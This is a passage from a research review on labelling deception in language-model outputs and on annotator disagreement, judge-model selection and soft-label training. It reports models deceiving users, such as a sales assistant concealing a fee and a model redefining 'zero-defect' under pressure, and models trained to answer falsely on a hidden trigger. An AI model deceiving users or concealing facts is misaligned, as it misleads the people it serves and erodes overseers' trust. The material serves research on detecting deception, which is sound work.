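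When Smith and colleagues read such cases themselves, they often agreed with the rater. This is a reason to distrust MASK's labels for individual transcripts, but it doesn't show that the rater was right, because a model can invent a detail by mistake and the rater had no better access to the model's beliefs than a person would. The two methods also measure different things. If MASK's proposition for the savings transcript were "the product has an exit charge", its label would depend only on turn 7, not on turns 3 and 5.

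Smith and colleagues consider the problem less serious for MASK's original purpose, which is to compare how often different models lie. If the method misses a similar share of deception in every model, the ranking still holds. But the method could make a model seem more honest than it is if the model admits the main fact and then embellishes the details around it.

### Possible ways around the problem

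Labelers could simplify the task by marking statements the model knows are false and ignoring intent. They would no longer have to judge the model's aims, but they would still have to judge its beliefs, and they would miss deception by omission. To learn what a model believes, developers could try asking it how likely its own statement is to be true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did this with several models in *Confidently Deceptive*. On one benchmark, without any instruction to give false answers, Qwen3-32B gave an average probability of 0.35 to answers that a monitor had flagged as deceptive and 0.81 to the rest.

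The method failed on some models that had been trained differently, to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. The training may have changed what they believed, or only what they reported believing. Asad and colleagues stress that they measured reports and did not verify beliefs.

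Labels can also come from a model's written reasoning. If the assistant writes "I'll hide the charge so that she buys", few annotators will doubt its aim. But a model may deceive without writing down a plan, and a detector tested only on cases with written plans may recognise those plans and miss deception that the model never spells out. Smith and colleagues expected this limitation to matter more as models could do more without written reasoning.

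Researchers disagree about how far to trust what models write about their thinking. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks each model to write out its thoughts beside its answer, and uses them to decide whether the model recognised that a software request was impossible. Casey and colleagues collect similar private notes but exclude them from their labels, because the model also writes them on request and knows they are recorded.

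Another approach is to train a known belief into a model and then see whether the model contradicts it. Developers can instill the belief by training the model on invented documents that treat it as fact. They still have to check that the training worked, which is harder if they also train the model to conceal the belief.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents that take actions. Suppose a log shows that the savings assistant opened the list of charges at turn 6 and copied out the exit charge. Ignorance would then be a poor explanation for its denial at turn 7, which would answer one of the two open questions. The log would not rule out a learned habit of denying charges, so the reader who wants proof of intention might still mark nothing.

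Smith and colleagues argue that, without some confidently labeled examples of strategic deception, nobody can confirm that a detector trained on simple lies also catches strategic ones. Some developers may hope that such a detector will work, and Smith and colleagues do not claim that it will fail.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The detector might learn a shortcut, such as recognising which player has the role that usually lies, so the test would need several different games. The test could show that a detector is useful on average, but not where deception begins in the savings transcript.

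### How well annotators agree

Despite these doubts, annotators agree well about deception in several recent datasets. In *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), two experts on deception in language models independently labelled a model's responses to 600 scenarios, looking for invented facts, concealed risks and vague wording that hid a problem.

| Domain | Same label | Cohen's kappa | Disagreements in 120 responses |
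|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 96.7% | 0.93 | 4 |
| Healthcare | 95.8% | 0.91 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 94.2% | 0.88 | 7 |
| Entertainment | 94.2% | 0.87 | 7 |
| Education | 78.3% | 0.55 | 26 |

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, c:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Chance agreement was about 0.51 for both economic and educational responses, so the low kappa for education reflects real disagreement rather than an unusual mix of labels. Educational responses made up a fifth of the total but more than half of the disagreements.

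Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling evasive wording from simplification for teaching. A teacher who says that electrons circle the nucleus like planets gives pupils a false picture, but usually to help them learn. Someone else could use the same sentence to hide a flaw in a product. The explanation is plausible, although the published figures do not show how many of the 26 disagreements involved this difficulty.

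The other scenarios may have been easier because the aim is explicit in many of them. In one economic scenario, a marketing manager wants to create "the illusion of a steep discount" on headphones and offers the model a share of the bonus. An annotator who reads that prompt hardly has to infer the purpose of a false original price. High agreement in *DECOR* is therefore little evidence that annotators would agree on transcripts like the savings conversation, where nobody states an aim.

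The experts settled all their disagreements by discussion. *DECOR*'s automatic detector was least accurate on education, where some of its apparent errors may match the label an expert gave before the discussion.

Liu and colleagues also found high agreement. Two researchers gave the same label to 46 of 50 responses (92 per cent) to impossible software requests, and to 45 of 50 responses (90 per cent) to requests for help in deceiving someone. With so few responses, the underlying rates could plausibly be between about 79 and 97 per cent. The paper reports kappas of 0.85 and 0.91, but these measure agreement between a judge model and the final human labels, after a third researcher had resolved the disagreements.

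Annotators who must infer intent can still agree if they know enough about the situation. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people read raw game logs to label the kinds of deception that AI players used, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.79. The players were imposters, so the annotators knew from the start that they had a reason to mislead.

Asad and colleagues compared their monitor's labels with the majority verdict of human annotators, leaving out items marked "unclear". The monitor's F-measure was 0.92 for deceptive responses and 0.83 for the others. About a fifth of the responses that the monitor cleared were deceptive according to the annotators. Differences in the instructions may explain part of this disagreement. The annotators judged whether a response would leave a reader with a false impression, and were told not to infer intent. The monitor needed evidence of a deliberate attempt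 to mislead before it could label a response deceptive, and had to clear the response when the evidence was ambiguous.

The F-measure of 0.92 therefore covers only cases that people felt able to decide. Asad and colleagues say that their responses have no ground-truth label for deception.

### Do narrow criteria simply leave out the hard cases?

Agreement may be this high because researchers define deception narrowly enough to exclude disputed cases. *SWE-DeceptionBench* partly fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues selected requests with clear engineering conflicts over merely difficult ones, and chose not to judge intent. In half of their scenarios, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, so annotators only have to decide whether the model helped. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions could put the boundary elsewhere.

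As with the guideline that excluded omissions, telling the five readers of the savings transcript to mark the first statement that contradicts the list of charges could get them all to mark turn 7 without changing anyone's mind about deception.

But narrow criteria can't fully explain high agreement. *DECOR*'s criteria included concealment and vague wording, yet its experts agreed on 92 per cent of responses overall, about the same rate as in *SWE-DeceptionBench*. Detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement either. Asad and colleagues gave their monitor's long and strict rubric to three other judge models, and the kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across 600 responses.

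Deception labels may depend at least as much on how much the scenario reveals about the speaker's aim as on the labeling criteria. Comparing existing datasets cannot separate these two influences, because the datasets differ in both. A fair test would give the same transcripts to several groups of annotators, vary the criteria and the background information separately, and keep every "unclear" answer.

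A narrow measure can be useful even if it leaves out disputed cases. Despite their criticisms, Smith and colleagues say that a detector with a precisely specified target in current models would be useful and harder to fake, even if that target is not strategic deception. Liu and colleagues found that adding a reminder to be honest cut the rate of deceptive responses to impossible requests from 63 to 18 per cent across four models. Someone who would draw the boundary differently can still learn from the size of that drop, because the criteria were the same with and without the reminder.

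The risk is that a model learns to mislead in ways the measure misses, such as leaving things out instead of lying. When a user demanded proof that some software had no defects, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at first explained that testing could not prove this. Under pressure, it redefined "zero-defect" to mean that no serious known defects remained within the scope of the tests, and said the software met that standard. A check for false statements could easily have missed the change in definition. Liu and colleagues presented it as deception because they compared the answer with what the user had asked for.

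A bank that compares versions of its assistant by how often they deny a listed charge would therefore need to separately count the charges they fail to mention.

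## How can error be told from a real difference of view?

Mistakes and real differences of view can produce the same labels, and a developer who confuses them will either train a model on mistakes or discard someone's considered judgment.

Disagreement that follows a pattern is one clue to a real difference of view. A person with a stricter standard should give stricter answers than others on many items, while careless answers should be scattered.

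### A hundred ratings for every prompt

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in judgments of harm. Each of 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked 100. For ratings in between, people were told to follow their own values.

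The researchers chose the prompts to provoke disagreement. A language model rewrote each of 5,692 existing prompts in 11 versions, from harmless to plainly harmful, and an algorithm then picked 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. The amount of disagreement in the dataset therefore doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary prompts.

People's ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59) and varied most when that level was between medium and fairly high. For example, a clinician or someone at risk might ask which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm, and people disagreed about how to rate that request.

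Li, Mire and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in ratings they could predict. Features of the request accounted for 27 per cent. Requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime were rated higher, while those involving psychological or social harm were rated relatively low. Annotators' traits accounted for only 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the model also included combinations of traits. Annotators gave higher ratings if they had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ratings. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own, though some of them slightly changed how much weight people gave to particular harms.

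The figure for traits is low partly because most of the variation is between requests, and an annotator's background can't explain why requests about trafficking get higher ratings than requests about the weather. But traits also leave much of the disagreement about any single request unexplained. That disagreement could come from personal views unrelated to demographics, or from carelessness. Each person rated each request only once, so the ratings don't measure how much one person's answers to the same request would vary.

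A test with language models suggests that some of the remainder is stable. Li, Mire and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average. When it was given the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, only slightly better than the 26.3 points with no examples. Random slips on one set of requests can't help predict ratings on another, so the improvement must come from something that stays the same within a person.

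An annotator's ratings can be predictable for reasons other than their view of harm. If someone rates everything high, a model can predict their ratings more easily after seeing a few of them, even if they would rank the requests in the same order as everyone else. Annotators in a group can also make the same mistake. If older annotators don't recognise a slang term, they may all rate a message containing it as harmless, and their age will predict the error.

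### How much can better procedure remove?

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that researchers who want to learn from disagreement must first remove the disagreement caused by tired annotators, unclear guidelines and faulty tools. They object to the idea that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because any set of labels contains some wrong answers.

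Their remedies are standard in the social sciences. Annotators should practise on sample items and get feedback before they start. Researchers should run a small pilot study and check whether each disagreement arose because the task was badly designed, the guidelines were ambiguous, or the annotators had to rely on personal judgment. Tasks should also be short, or split into small pieces, because people make more errors as they tire. Each annotator in PluriHarms gave 150 ratings, which is a lot by that standard, so fatigue may explain some of the spread.

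Kraus and Kroll don't expect good procedure to remove everything. They adopt a scale with three kinds of task:

- Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error.
- Identifying what a picture shows can be defined well in guidelines, but some pictures really are ambiguous.
- Identifying sexist or political language requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so researchers should expect disagreement and keep it.

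The scale helps a project decide how much disagreement to expect, but it classifies whole tasks, and a single label can involve more than one kind of judgment. In the savings transcript, the existence of the exit charge is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about what the assistant should have told the customer. Classifying the task as subjective doesn't show whether a reader who didn't flag turn 3 missed the omission or noticed it and excused it.

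The annotators of *ToxiREX* decided item by item whether a disagreement was an error or a real difference of view, and sometimes accepted two different answers as correct. In most annotation projects, nobody asks annotators whether they would accept a second answer.

### From a view to a vote

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-part mathematical model of how a rater gets from reading an item to recording a label.

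A person's response set is all the answers they would consider reasonable after reading carefully. For the question "Is the claim at turn 5 deceptive?", it could be only yes, only no, or both. The symbol θ* stands for the share of people with each response set.

A distracted person may then lapse, acting on a different response set from the one careful reading would have produced. A table, E, gives the probability of lapsing from each response set into each of the others.

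Finally, most projects make people pick one answer. Someone who considers only "no" reasonable will pick "no", but someone who considers both reasonable has to choose somehow. A second table, F, records how often people with each response set end up choosing each answer. The shares of the vote, O, are then

O = F E θ*

A developer normally sees only the vote, which reveals little. For example, suppose three groups of 100 annotators answer the question about turn 5. Annotators who accept both answers toss a coin to choose one, and so do those who haven't read the transcript.

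| Group | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Did not read | Votes for "yes" | Votes for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Torn | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Careless | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

In the torn group, the 10 people who accept only "yes" vote for it, and so do half of the 60 who accept both:

0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.40

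All three groups split 40 to 60, so every statistic calculated from those totals is the same for all three. A majority vote gives "no", and a soft label, which records the share of annotators behind each answer, gives 0.4 and 0.6.

The right decision still differs between the groups. Suppose a bank wants to review any sales claim that at least half of careful readers could reasonably call deceptive. In the torn group 70 people accept "yes", so the bank should review the claim, but in the firm group only 40 do, so it shouldn't. In the careless group, the bank should find better annotators before deciding.

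Guerdan and colleagues prove that votes reveal people's response sets only if the task offers as many answers as there are response sets. A yes-or-no question has two answers but three response sets (yes, no, or both), so infinitely many mixtures of views fit the same vote. Adding a third answer solves this if people are told to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If it were labelled "unsure" instead, people who had lost concentration would also choose it.

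The problem grows with the number of answers. Readers of the savings transcript choose between turn 3, turn 5, turn 7 and no deception, so there are 15 possible response sets, or combinations of answers that a reader might accept. Two of the five readers marked turn 5, and one each marked turn 3, turn 7 and no deception. Suppose the two who marked turn 5 would also accept turn 7, because they can see why someone might wait for an outright falsehood. Suppose too that the reader who marked no deception would accept turn 7 as the best candidate, and that the other two would accept only the turn they marked. Turn 7 is then acceptable to four readers and turn 5 to only two, although turn 5 won the vote. If, with the same five marks, the two readers at turn 5 would accept turn 3 instead of turn 7, and nobody else would accept a second answer, turn 3 is the most widely accepted, with three readers.

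The model assumes that people with the same response set resolve their indecision in roughly the same way, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. It also covers only tasks with a fixed list of answers. It doesn't apply to a scale from 0 to 100 like the one in PluriHarms, though such a scale also hides how wide a range of numbers each person would have considered reasonable.

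### Choosing between judge models

Before relying on a judge model, developers usually have people and several candidate judges label the same items, then choose the judge that agrees with people most often. This method can pick the wrong judge if people and models differ in how they choose a label when more than one seems reasonable.

Suppose the torn group's labels are the standard, and two candidate judges each answer the question about turn 5 many times.

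| | Votes for "yes" | Accepts "yes" | Accepts "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn annotators | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Judge A | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Judge B | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Judge A finds the same answers reasonable as people do, in the same proportions, but it always chooses "yes" when it finds both reasonable. Judge B never finds both reasonable. Judge B does better on the usual comparison because its votes match the human votes exactly. But if the bank reviews every claim that at least half of readers could call deceptive, only judge A leads to the same decision as the annotators.

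Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the last two columns of the table by summing the squared differences between them, so a lower score is better. Judge A scores 0, and Judge B scores (0.7 − 0.4)² + (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.18.

They tested the idea on 11 rating tasks that already had human votes, including toxicity, factual accuracy, relevance and whether one sentence follows from another. They asked commercial language models to label each item ten times, both with a single answer and with every answer that could reasonably apply. The models differed widely in how they chose a single answer when more than one could apply. When judging whether a summary was fluent, the estimated chance that a model would include "fluent" among the reasonable answers, after rejecting it as the single answer, ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

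Guerdan and colleagues then compared judges on two practical jobs. One was filtering, where a good judge blocks the same outputs people would. The other was estimating how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity. Across the 11 tasks and nine models in the final version of the study, they found that a judge chosen in the usual way could perform up to 31 per cent worse than one chosen by response sets. In an example published with their code, the usual method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

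The 31 per cent is the largest gap they found, and on some tasks the usual method picked the right judge. For the fluency of summaries, though, one common measure of how closely votes match ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. This happened even when people were assumed to accept only the answer they voted for, because the models did not behave that way.

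A larger reservation is that the study never observed people's response sets, because the existing datasets contained only votes. Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the sets with a single number for each task, β, the probability that someone who voted against a label such as "toxic" would also have accepted it. They tried a range of values for β based on how the language models behaved, and assumed that nobody who voted for the label would have accepted the opposite answer. The toxicity data also had a single category for "no" and "unsure", which combined people who rejected the label with people who might have accepted it.

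The experiments therefore show that the usual method fails if people are as indecisive as models plausibly are, but they didn't measure how indecisive people are. When β was below about 0.2 or 0.3, the best vote-based measure did nearly as well as response sets. The toxicity task may also overstate the problem, because the researchers deliberately chose comments that people had disagreed on.

A developer with an old dataset can find out how much this matters without relabelling all of it. Guerdan and colleagues found that they could estimate the missing information from about 100 ratings in which a person gave both a single answer and a full response set. The judge they chose using these estimates was almost as good as the one they would have chosen with complete data.

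### What careless response sets do to the ranking

People can be careless about response sets too. Guerdan and colleagues show when this changes which judge comes first. Let h be the list of shares in which people accept each answer, and let a and b be the same lists for judges A and B. The difference between the two judges' scores is

|h − a|² − |h − b|² = |a|² − |b|² + 2h · (b − a)

Only the last term depends on people's answers. If lapses shift h by d, the difference between the scores changes by 2d · (b − a). Lapses unrelated to how the judges differ tend to cancel out, but lapses that push people's answers towards the worse judge can reverse the ranking.

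In the example above, judge A leads by 0.18. Suppose a share e of the annotators tick only "no" without reading. The gap then shrinks by 0.36e, so judge B would overtake judge A only if more than half of the annotators did this. If the lead were smaller, fewer such annotators could reverse it.

Guerdan and colleagues conclude that even quick, noisy response sets are a sound basis for choosing a judge model. Their simulations support this, but the simulated judges' errors were random and unrelated to people's errors. In practice the two could easily be related. For example, tired annotators and a weak judge may both miss details in a long transcript, and the judge would then get credit for sharing the annotators' mistake. Guerdan and colleagues also warn that careless responses still distort any estimate of a judge's absolute quality.

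### Can a model predict where people will split?

Getting several people to label every item is expensive. If a language model could predict which items people will disagree about, a developer could send only those to more annotators.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. For each item, the model had to predict p, the share of annotators who would say "yes". The study used two measures because each misses something. The first checked whether the predicted variance, p(1 − p), rose and fell with the real variance. A prediction of 60 per cent when the truth is 40 per cent has the right variance, 0.24, but puts the majority on the wrong side. The second measure was therefore the average distance between the predicted and real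 shares.

Ni and colleagues were mainly interested in reasoning. Some models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Ni and colleagues compared models of this type, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with models built on the same base but trained on human feedback, at five sizes and with several kinds of prompt.

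The effect of reasoning depended on how the model had been trained. On 200 items per dataset where at least a third of annotators took the minority view, the reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Making them reason for longer gave no significant improvement on these items. The models trained on human feedback did better in 70 per cent of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step.

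The reasoning models were at a disadvantage only on disputed items. On a random sample, where annotators mostly agreed, they came closer to the real shares in 62 per cent of comparisons. A plausible explanation is that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to settle on one answer, which works well only when people agree. The comparison can't fully isolate that cause, because four of the five reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and had not gone through the reward training themselves. All of these models are also old, so the results are better evidence of a risk in this kind of training than of what the best current models can do.

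The wording of the question mattered even more. Asking a model directly what percentage of annotators would say "yes" worked better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers, and did so in 98 per cent of comparisons on disputed items. This makes sense because a model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split should give the majority label all ten times, which looks like complete agreement. Including five worked examples in the prompt improved predictions about hate speech but worsened those about chatbot preferences.

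Even a perfect prediction of annotators' votes, such as a 40 to 60 split on turn 5, would not show whether the annotators were sure of their answers, torn or careless. Such predictions can help a developer decide where to collect more labels, but someone still has to ask the annotators what their answers mean.

### Testing a disagreement

The simplest test is to give the same person the same item again, after enough time to forget the first answer. Suppose two annotators disagree on 40 per cent of yes-or-no items, and each changes 18 per cent of his or her own answers on a second pass. That rate of change is what one would expect if each person randomly departs from a settled answer 10 per cent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). Two people with identical settled views would then also disagree 18 per cent of the time. If d is the share of items on which their settled views differ, then

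0.18(1 − d) + 0.82d = 0.40

which makes d about 0.34. Slips explain some of the disagreement, but the annotators also hold different views on about a third of the items.

Asking people to vote again can mislead if it is the only test. On a second pass, nobody in the firm group would change their vote on turn 5. In the careless group about 10 people would, because half of the 20 who didn't read would click differently. In the torn group about 30 would, because about half of the 60 coin tosses would come out differently. A developer who dropped the least consistent annotators would lose the thoughtful people in the torn group before the careless ones.

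Judge models also need to be tested with repeated ratings. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judge models contradict themselves when they rate the same text more than once, so a single run is weak evidence that a model disagrees with people.

Letting annotators tick every reasonable answer separates the torn group from the other two, because sixty of its members would tick both. For a question with two or three answers, this may be less work than struggling to choose one, though Guerdan and colleagues expect it to take longer when there are many options. Some annotators might tick everything to avoid thinking, so a project should include a few items with only one defensible answer. Anyone who ticks both answers on those items is probably not reading them.

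Asking readers for their reasons helps identify errors. If a reader marks turn 5 of the savings transcript and explains that nothing before it was misleading, the researcher can point out that turn 3 left out a fee. A reader who had overlooked the fee will probably move the mark, while one who replies that customers can look up fees has a view about what sellers should tell buyers. People can invent reasons after they answer, as the music studies suggested, so a reason is stronger evidence if it also predicts the person's answers on other items. For example, a reader who excuses this omission should excuse similar ones elsewhere.

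Annotators should give their answers before they see a label suggested by an AI system. Suppose the system suggests "no" for turn 5, and 10 of the 40 people in the firm group who would have said "yes" leave the suggestion in place. The vote becomes 30 to 70, and the chance that two randomly chosen votes match rises from 52 to 58 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. If a project needs suggestions to save time, it can measure their influence by withholding them from a random half of its annotators. If the half with suggestions agrees more, and the extra agreement is always on the suggested label, annotators may be deferring to the suggestions instead of using their own judgment. They may also be using the suggestions to correct real slips, and the developer can check for this on items with a known answer.

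The last test is to clarify the task and see what disagreement remains. It works best to supply missing context first and refine unclear definitions second, because changing both at once would hide which one had caused the disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper by Guerdan and others, calls the first problem ambiguity and the second vagueness. For the savings transcript, the bank could first tell readers whether the customer had already received the list of fees. If the reader who chose turn 3 then moves to turn 5, missing context was the cause. The bank should refine its definition of deception only after this step.

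Higher agreement after a definition changes may only mean that annotators are following the rule. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Their detailed rules produced high agreement, but also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. To guard against this, annotators can give both the label that the new rules require and the label they would choose themselves. If their own labels still differ, clarifying the definition has not resolved the disagreement, and more training in the rule will not resolve it either.

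## What should a model be trained on when labels conflict?

Retesting annotators, asking for their reasons and supplying missing context will settle some conflicts. Others will remain, and training still needs a target for every example. Suppose a bank trains a monitor to estimate, after each turn t of a sales conversation, the probability q(t) that deception has begun. If y(t) is the target, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

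loss = −[y(t) log q(t) + (1 − y(t)) log(1 − q(t))]

The loss is lowest when q(t) equals y(t), so the monitor learns to output whatever target the bank chose. For the savings transcript, let p(t) be the share of readers who think deception has begun by turn t. The bank can derive quite different targets from the readers' marks.

| Target | Turns 1–2 | Turns 3–4 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
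| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjudication, if the ruling favours turn 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One target per reader | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Disputed region left out | 0 | no target | no target | 1 |

### One answer for everyone

Majority vote sets y(t) to 1 if p(t) is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, so the labels mark deception as beginning at turn 5. They don't record the margin, so turn 5, which split the readers three to two, gets the same label as a turn on which all five saw deception. A monitor that outputs 0.6 at turn 5 has a loss of 0.51, while one that outputs 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so training rewards certainty. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If 60 per cent of all informed readers would see deception by turn 5, a random panel of five would still vote the other way 32 per cent of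 the time.

Majority labels can contradict one another. Suppose three readers agree that a claim is deceptive if it is unsupported and the customer relied on it. One thinks both conditions hold, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Two of the three say the claim was unsupported and two say the customer relied on it, but two also say it was not deceptive.

Adjudication replaces the marks with one onset, o, and sets y(t) to 1 from turn o onward. Discussion can correct oversights, as it probably did for the Who&When experts. But adjudication could put the onset at turn 3, 5 or 7, or result in a label of no deception, and the target leaves out any objections.

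Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, doubt that discussion or clearer instructions can settle questions such as what counts as harassment. Any classifier will therefore side with some people against others. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that safety labels from demographically diverse annotators contradicted one another. Existing ways of combining the labels left the contradictions in place and erased differences between groups of annotators who shared several traits.

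### Keeping the votes

A soft label uses the vote shares themselves as the target, so y(t) = p(t). With m annotators and any number of possible labels, the target for label k is

p(k) = (number of annotators who chose k) / m

and the loss is −Σ p(k) log q(k). At turn 5, a monitor that answers 0.6 now has the lowest possible loss, 0.67, while one that answers 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. The target keeps the size of each camp but not who was in it. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which uses the same definition, cautions that shares from a few annotators may differ from those in the wider population.

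Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared training on soft labels with training on majority votes for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and classifying ambiguous photographs. They used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's predictions were from the annotators' vote shares. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 13, 16 and 32 per cent respectively. The paper gives 32 per cent as the average, but its results show that this is the largest of the three reductions. Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on the sentence task and hardly changed on the other two. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed model, so the gains from training a whole model this way could differ.

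Developers can also train a model on individual votes. If three of five annotators said "yes", the example can be labeled "yes" on about three of every five passes through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing a vote at random on each pass has the same expected loss as training on the soft label. They tested this on photographs with about 50 votes each and measured the loss against the full set of votes.

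| Training target | Loss against the human votes |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 |
| Majority vote, softened equally for every image | 0.626 |
| Soft label | 0.510 |
| One vote drawn at random on each pass | 0.505 |

Softening every label by the same amount achieved nearly half of the improvement, so only the rest depends on knowing which images people disagreed about. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five votes per image, the loss with soft labels rose to 0.586, while cycling through the five votes gave a slightly lower loss of 0.565. They ran each of these settings only five times, so such a small difference is weak evidence that cycling works better.

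More complex methods of training on disagreement may not be worth the trouble. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive comparison from 2025 in which soft labels and separate votes both outperformed them. It adds that matching human vote shares is not the same as making good decisions.

### Mistakes in the mix

A soft label gives a careless mistake the same weight as a considered objection, so the firm group of annotators and the careless group had the same soft label.

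On clear cases, majority vote removes careless errors better than soft labels do. Suppose each of five readers gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, at random. On a turn that all five would call deceptive if they read carefully, the soft label will average 0.9, so the monitor learns to be uncertain about a case on which careful readers would agree. The majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But on a turn that divides careful readers, majority vote also removes their real disagreement.

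If the developer knows the rate of slips, e, from repeated ratings, a simple correction is available. When a share s of readers would say "yes" after careful reading, the observed share averages s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e. Solving for s gives

s = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.1, the correction changes an observed share of 0.9 to 1 and a share of 0.6 to 0.625. It works on average over many items, but five votes are too few to correct one item reliably. It also fails if the slips follow a pattern, for example if everyone overlooks omissions.

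Singh and colleagues reply that the vote shares are the correct target when annotators "legitimately disagree". This assumes that someone has already removed the annotators' careless errors. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) provides better evidence. It uses new human labels for two image sets to separate the gain from correcting labels from the gain from using soft labels. On the more ambiguous set, replacing the new majority labels with soft labels raised accuracy by a further 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, so soft labels did more than correct wrong answers, at least for images.

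A developer can also ask annotators to check one another's reasons before counting votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, explained their answers, and then judged whether each answer and its explanation were valid. Counting only the answers that passed this check would give a cleaner soft label. In the savings transcript, the vote for turn 3 would count if other readers accepted that leaving out a fee can deceive, even if they would not have marked the turn themselves. A majority could still reject a minority's reasons as invalid, so the check should allow people to accept a reason they don't share.

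### A separate prediction for each annotator

Another way to handle slips is to train the model to predict what each annotator would say. The model receives the text x and the annotator's identity j, and the loss is

loss = −(1/m) Σ log q(y(j) | x, j)

where y(j) is annotator j's label. As with the predictions in PluriHarms, the model can learn what is consistent in a person's answers, including consistent mistakes, but not random slips.

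Leonardelli and colleagues ran a contest in which teams predicted vote shares, individual annotators' answers, or both. One item asked how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" matches "Have you ever seen an alien?" in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. The four annotators answered −3, −1, 4 and 5, so the average, 1.25, doesn't reflect any annotator's view. A soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer, keeps all four. Training on each annotator's answers also shows whether the two who gave low scores are strict about other pairs. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model ten examples of each annotator's past answers and had it predict new ones. Adding up these predictions gave competitive estimates of the vote shares, so a developer can model individuals and still produce soft labels.

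Gordon and colleagues use individual predictions to build a jury. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. The model combines a language model with the kind of system that recommends films, which learns a person's tastes from that person's ratings and those of similar people. The developer then assigns the seats, for example six to women and six to men. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating, and takes the median of the juries' averages:

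verdict(x) = median over juries of [average predicted rating of x by the jurors]

Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for this task. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the dataset's annotators. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one score per comment. Modelling individuals also helped with the ordinary task of predicting the average rating, reducing the error from 0.41 to 0.27.

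The median protects a verdict from bad predictions about a few jurors, but not from an error that affects most of them. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments, so much of a juror's predicted view has to be inferred from similar people. Group membership may be a weak predictor, as it was in PluriHarms. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing individual jurors instead of using a group average.

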